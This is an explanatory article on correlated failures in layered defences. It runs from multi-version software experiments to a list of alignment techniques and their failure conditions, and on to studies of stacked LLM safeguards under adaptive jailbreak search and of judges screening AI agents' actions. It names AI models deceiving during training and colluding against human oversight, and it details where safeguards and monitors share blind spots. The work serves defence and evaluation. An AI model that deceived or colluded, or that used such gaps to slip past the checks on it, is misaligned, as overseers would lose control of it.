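The failures of two layers can have a correlation of 1 only if both layers fail equally often. If one fails 2 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the highest possible correlation is 0.43. At that correlation, the weaker layer fails every time the stronger one does, so a layer can add no protection even when the correlation is moderate.

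Overload can weaken a layered defense even when two layers share no blind spot, as long as both get worse under the same load. Suppose one prompt in ten is crowded, and two safeguards each fail on 2 percent of ordinary prompts and half of crowded ones. Within each group of prompts, their failures are independent. Each safeguard fails on 6.8 percent of prompts overall, so if their failures were also independent overall, both would fail on 0.46 percent of prompts. Instead, both fail on 2.5 percent, and nearly all of those prompts are crowded. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of varying difficulty.

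### Programs from separate teams

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, rejected the assumption that separately written programs fail independently and measured how often they fail together. The researchers had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

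The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The programs came from two universities, and all the common faults found in a first analysis involved programs from both.

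In one shared mistake, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.4, yet the first program would have been useless as a backup for the second.

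Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs, deciding by majority vote, were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs. However, some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

Voting in groups of three also helped the 48 programs written by AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, lowering the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of the total when the 48 programs ran individually, so much of the gain came from outvoting it.

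Voting helped less against a mistake that many agents made. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The programs came from five agent systems, and all but OpenAI's Codex produced at least one that failed. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

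### When different methods help

Knight and Leveson let the students choose their own methods. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller showed that requiring teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing, reduces joint failures. Two programs can even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided each method works well on the inputs where the other is likely to fail. For example, if five programs are divided among three equally good methods and harm requires all five to fail, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1.

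Combining programs from different methods doesn't help if one method is too weak. Suppose programs from method A fail on 2 percent of one half of the inputs and 10 percent of the other half, while programs from method B fail on 40 percent of the first half and 8 percent of the second. One program from each method will both fail on 0.8 percent of inputs, which is less than the 1.44 percent that would be expected if their failures were independent. But two programs from method A will both fail on only 0.52 percent. A second A program is less different from the first than a B program would be, but it is a better backup because it is much more reliable.

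It's also hard to know in advance that two methods have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this for a real system. Knight and Leveson's data showed a positive correlation, and the only negative correlation the review mentions comes from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately inserted errors.

### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to techniques for making AI systems safe. They consider seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

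- Cost: developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept weaker models.
- Leaps: AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Deception: models pretend early in training to share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against human oversight.
- Spreading misbehavior: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
- Hard checking: judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
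- Bad generalization: models carry their safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Basic idea | Vulnerable to |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train a model on people's ratings | Leaps, deception, spreading misbehavior, hard checking, bad generalization |
| AI feedback | Train a model on another model's ratings | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | Let a weaker supervisor train a stronger model | The same six |
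| Debate | Have two AIs argue before a human judge | Leaps, collusion, spreading misbehavior, hard checking, bad generalization; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, bad generalization |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost; leaps and collusion are unclear |
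| Iterated amplification | Have people split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train on the results | Cost, bad generalization |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since the only weakness they share in the table is bad generalization. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but whether debate works in practice is still an open question.

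This analysis is exploratory and theoretical, and it includes no measurements of failures. Some of its classifications are uncertain. For example, deception and collusion appear in the text as risks of iterated amplification, but the table lists neither as a weakness. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition also won't necessarily fail on the same occasions, so the overlaps can't be converted into values of ρ.

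Overload could affect several of the techniques, though it isn't one of the seven conditions. A model rating long answers or a person judging a long debate could lose track of the content.

### A stack of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failure directly, in a study from August 2026. They protected a model with seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for unusual text
- a guard model with 8 billion weights
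- two detectors that read the protected model's internal state
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a layer that gives the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used Vicuna 7B as their main model and repeated the study with Llama 2 7B, both from 2023. They chose Vicuna because it refuses relatively little, and they needed safeguard failures to compare.

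They used adaptive testing, in which an automated search adjusts its prompts to the safeguard it faces. It covered 100 harmful requests, with three separate runs. "Failing together" can mean three different things in such a test:

- Same requests: the search adapts to each safeguard separately, and the comparison shows whether the same requests get past both. The actual prompts differ.
- Same prompts: both safeguards face identical prompts, as the joint failure formula requires.
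- Whole stack: the search adapts to all the layers at once, which is closest to what a deployed system would face.

A result for one of these doesn't determine the others. For instance, two safeguards might both fail on the same request, but each only with prompts that the other would have caught.

In the same-request comparison, the guard model failed too rarely for its correlations to mean much. The correlations between the other six safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Two runs against Vicuna with no safeguard correlated almost as strongly as the highest pair, averaging 0.620 across three estimates that ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. So no pair of these six safeguards was distinguishable from two runs against the undefended model.

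Much of the agreement seems to come from the requests themselves, because Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others. Adjusting for this lowered the average correlation among the 15 pairs without the guard model by 71 percent, from 0.585 to 0.171. For Llama 2, the same adjustment lowered the correlation by only 34 percent. However, the Vicuna adjustment is based on how readily Vicuna refuses each request, so it could also remove correlation caused by a weakness that Vicuna shares with its safeguards.

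One pair of safeguards had a correlation of 1.000 in the same-prompt comparison, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Four of the seven safeguards returned Vicuna's own answer to almost every prompt. Without the results for unprotected Vicuna, a reader could easily mistake these inactive safeguards for working ones that share a blind spot.

The whole-stack test shows what the extra layers bought and what they cost. False refusals are harmless prompts that got no answer.

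| Protection for Vicuna | Harmful requests that succeeded | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 percent | 8 percent |
| Guard model alone | 3 percent | 26 percent |
| The other six safeguards | 57 percent | 82 percent |
| All seven | 2 percent | 83 percent |

Adding six layers to the guard model reduced harmful answers by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, but more than tripled false refusals. On a second set of harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398 of 400.

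Testing the layers separately also made the stack look better than it was. Based on which requests got past each of the six safeguards separately, 47 percent should have got past the full stack, but 57 percent did. For harmless prompts, the separate results predicted a refusal rate of 60 percent. Independent refusals would have added up to 81 percent, since any one layer can block a prompt, but the layers often refused the same ones. The full stack actually refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no single layer had refused. Some layers change the prompt or the way the model answers, which affects later layers.

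Even the guard model's success depended on the test. In a second kind of adaptive testing, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, 19 percent of the requests got past the guard model instead of 3 percent. The failure rates and correlations therefore describe these safeguards on this model under this test. Newer models may behave differently, and Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't add distractors or long documents, so their results don't show how overload affects layered safeguards.

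### A second model or a different kind of check

Newer models show a clearer pattern. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that read an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, and either allow or block it. Some checks were language models acting as judges, and one was a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text.

Two Claude judges each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. Both missed 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if they had failed independently. By the joint failure formula, that is a correlation of about 0.43. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3 percent, about what we would expect if they failed independently.

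To compare pairs with different failure rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers a stack is worth:

number of layers = log(joint miss rate) / log(typical miss rate)

The score is the log of the rate at which all the layers miss together, divided by the log of their typical miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the layers' individual rates. Two independent layers score 2. The two Claude judges score log 0.052 / log 0.105, or about 1.3.

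| Pair | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 1.22–1.32 |
| DeepSeek judge and a Claude or GPT judge | 1.26–1.34 |
| Fixed rules and a Claude or GPT judge | 1.86–2.09 |

These figures count a case passed to a human as a miss. A judge from another developer helped barely more than another Claude model, while a different kind of check added nearly a full extra layer of protection. In the software experiments, too, changing the method mattered more than changing the supplier.

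The fixed rules have serious limits, however. They missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems and similar tools, which they weren't written for. On risky commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and pairs of layers that included the rules were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Yang also didn't use adaptive testing, and someone who knows the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

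Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20 percent but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A developer therefore has to test the layers together to find out what each one adds.

### Choosing a different second layer

Each explanation for overload failures favors a different kind of second layer. The table shows how far researchers have tested each choice.

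| Second layer | Explanation that favors it | Tested for joint failure? | Tested for joint failure under load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | Shared safety tuning | Yes, with little gain for judges of agent actions | Only on ordinary questions |
| A model with another architecture | Shared architecture | Only on exam questions, with one Mamba model | No |
| A model trained on other data | Shared training data | Yes, in small models | No |
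| A check that never reads the whole input | Shared architecture, or too little practice with long inputs | Partly, in checks on agent actions | No |

Using another developer's model as a second layer should help if the two companies teach refusal with different examples, though in the twin study this mattered mostly for prompts that resembled those examples. Separate companies may also use similar examples. In the test with random words, different models got worse on different ordinary questions, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the same is true of refusals.

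If attention causes the shared failures, a different architecture should help. A Mamba model without attention is the obvious candidate, but it could be like method B in the earlier example, different but too weak on crowded prompts to pair well with a transformer. Hybrids are stronger, but they still use attention, so they might fail on many of the same prompts as a transformer.

Training models on different data can make them less likely to fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from the training sample from errors that come from randomness in training. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of getting a certain kind of case wrong. Three models trained on independent samples would all get it wrong 0.1 percent of the time. But if they share one sample, and the error occurs because that sample lacks such cases, all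 three would fail together 10 percent of the time. Retraining on the same sample helps only when the error comes from randomness in training.

In the twin study, a new pretraining run mattered more than a new data recipe, so a second run on the same data might provide some of the diversity a developer wants. But separate samples of ordinary text won't help if they all contain too few crowded prompts. In that case, the second layer needs training specifically on crowded prompts.

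The last option changes what the second layer reads. This has a precedent in software, where running the same program on a slightly different input can avoid a failure. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had caused Knight and Leveson's programs to fail. The chance of another failure ranged from zero to 99 percent, depending on the fault.

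Reading less can also protect a model from overload, as it did for the search model that read one document at a time in the HotpotQA tests. Yang's safety checks similarly read a proposed action without the conversation that led to it, so a long conversation can't overload them. But the judges still missed many of the same actions, so reading less doesn't remove every shared weakness.

A check that reads only part of the input can also miss harm that depends on context. A request may look innocent until the reader connects it with something 20 pages earlier. If the overloaded model selects which part the check reads, it may leave out the passage it overlooked.

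Splitting the whole prompt into pieces and checking each one avoids that choice but creates many chances for a false alarm. If the check wrongly flags each piece of a harmless 50-piece prompt with an independent probability of 1 percent, it will block the prompt about 40 percent of the time.
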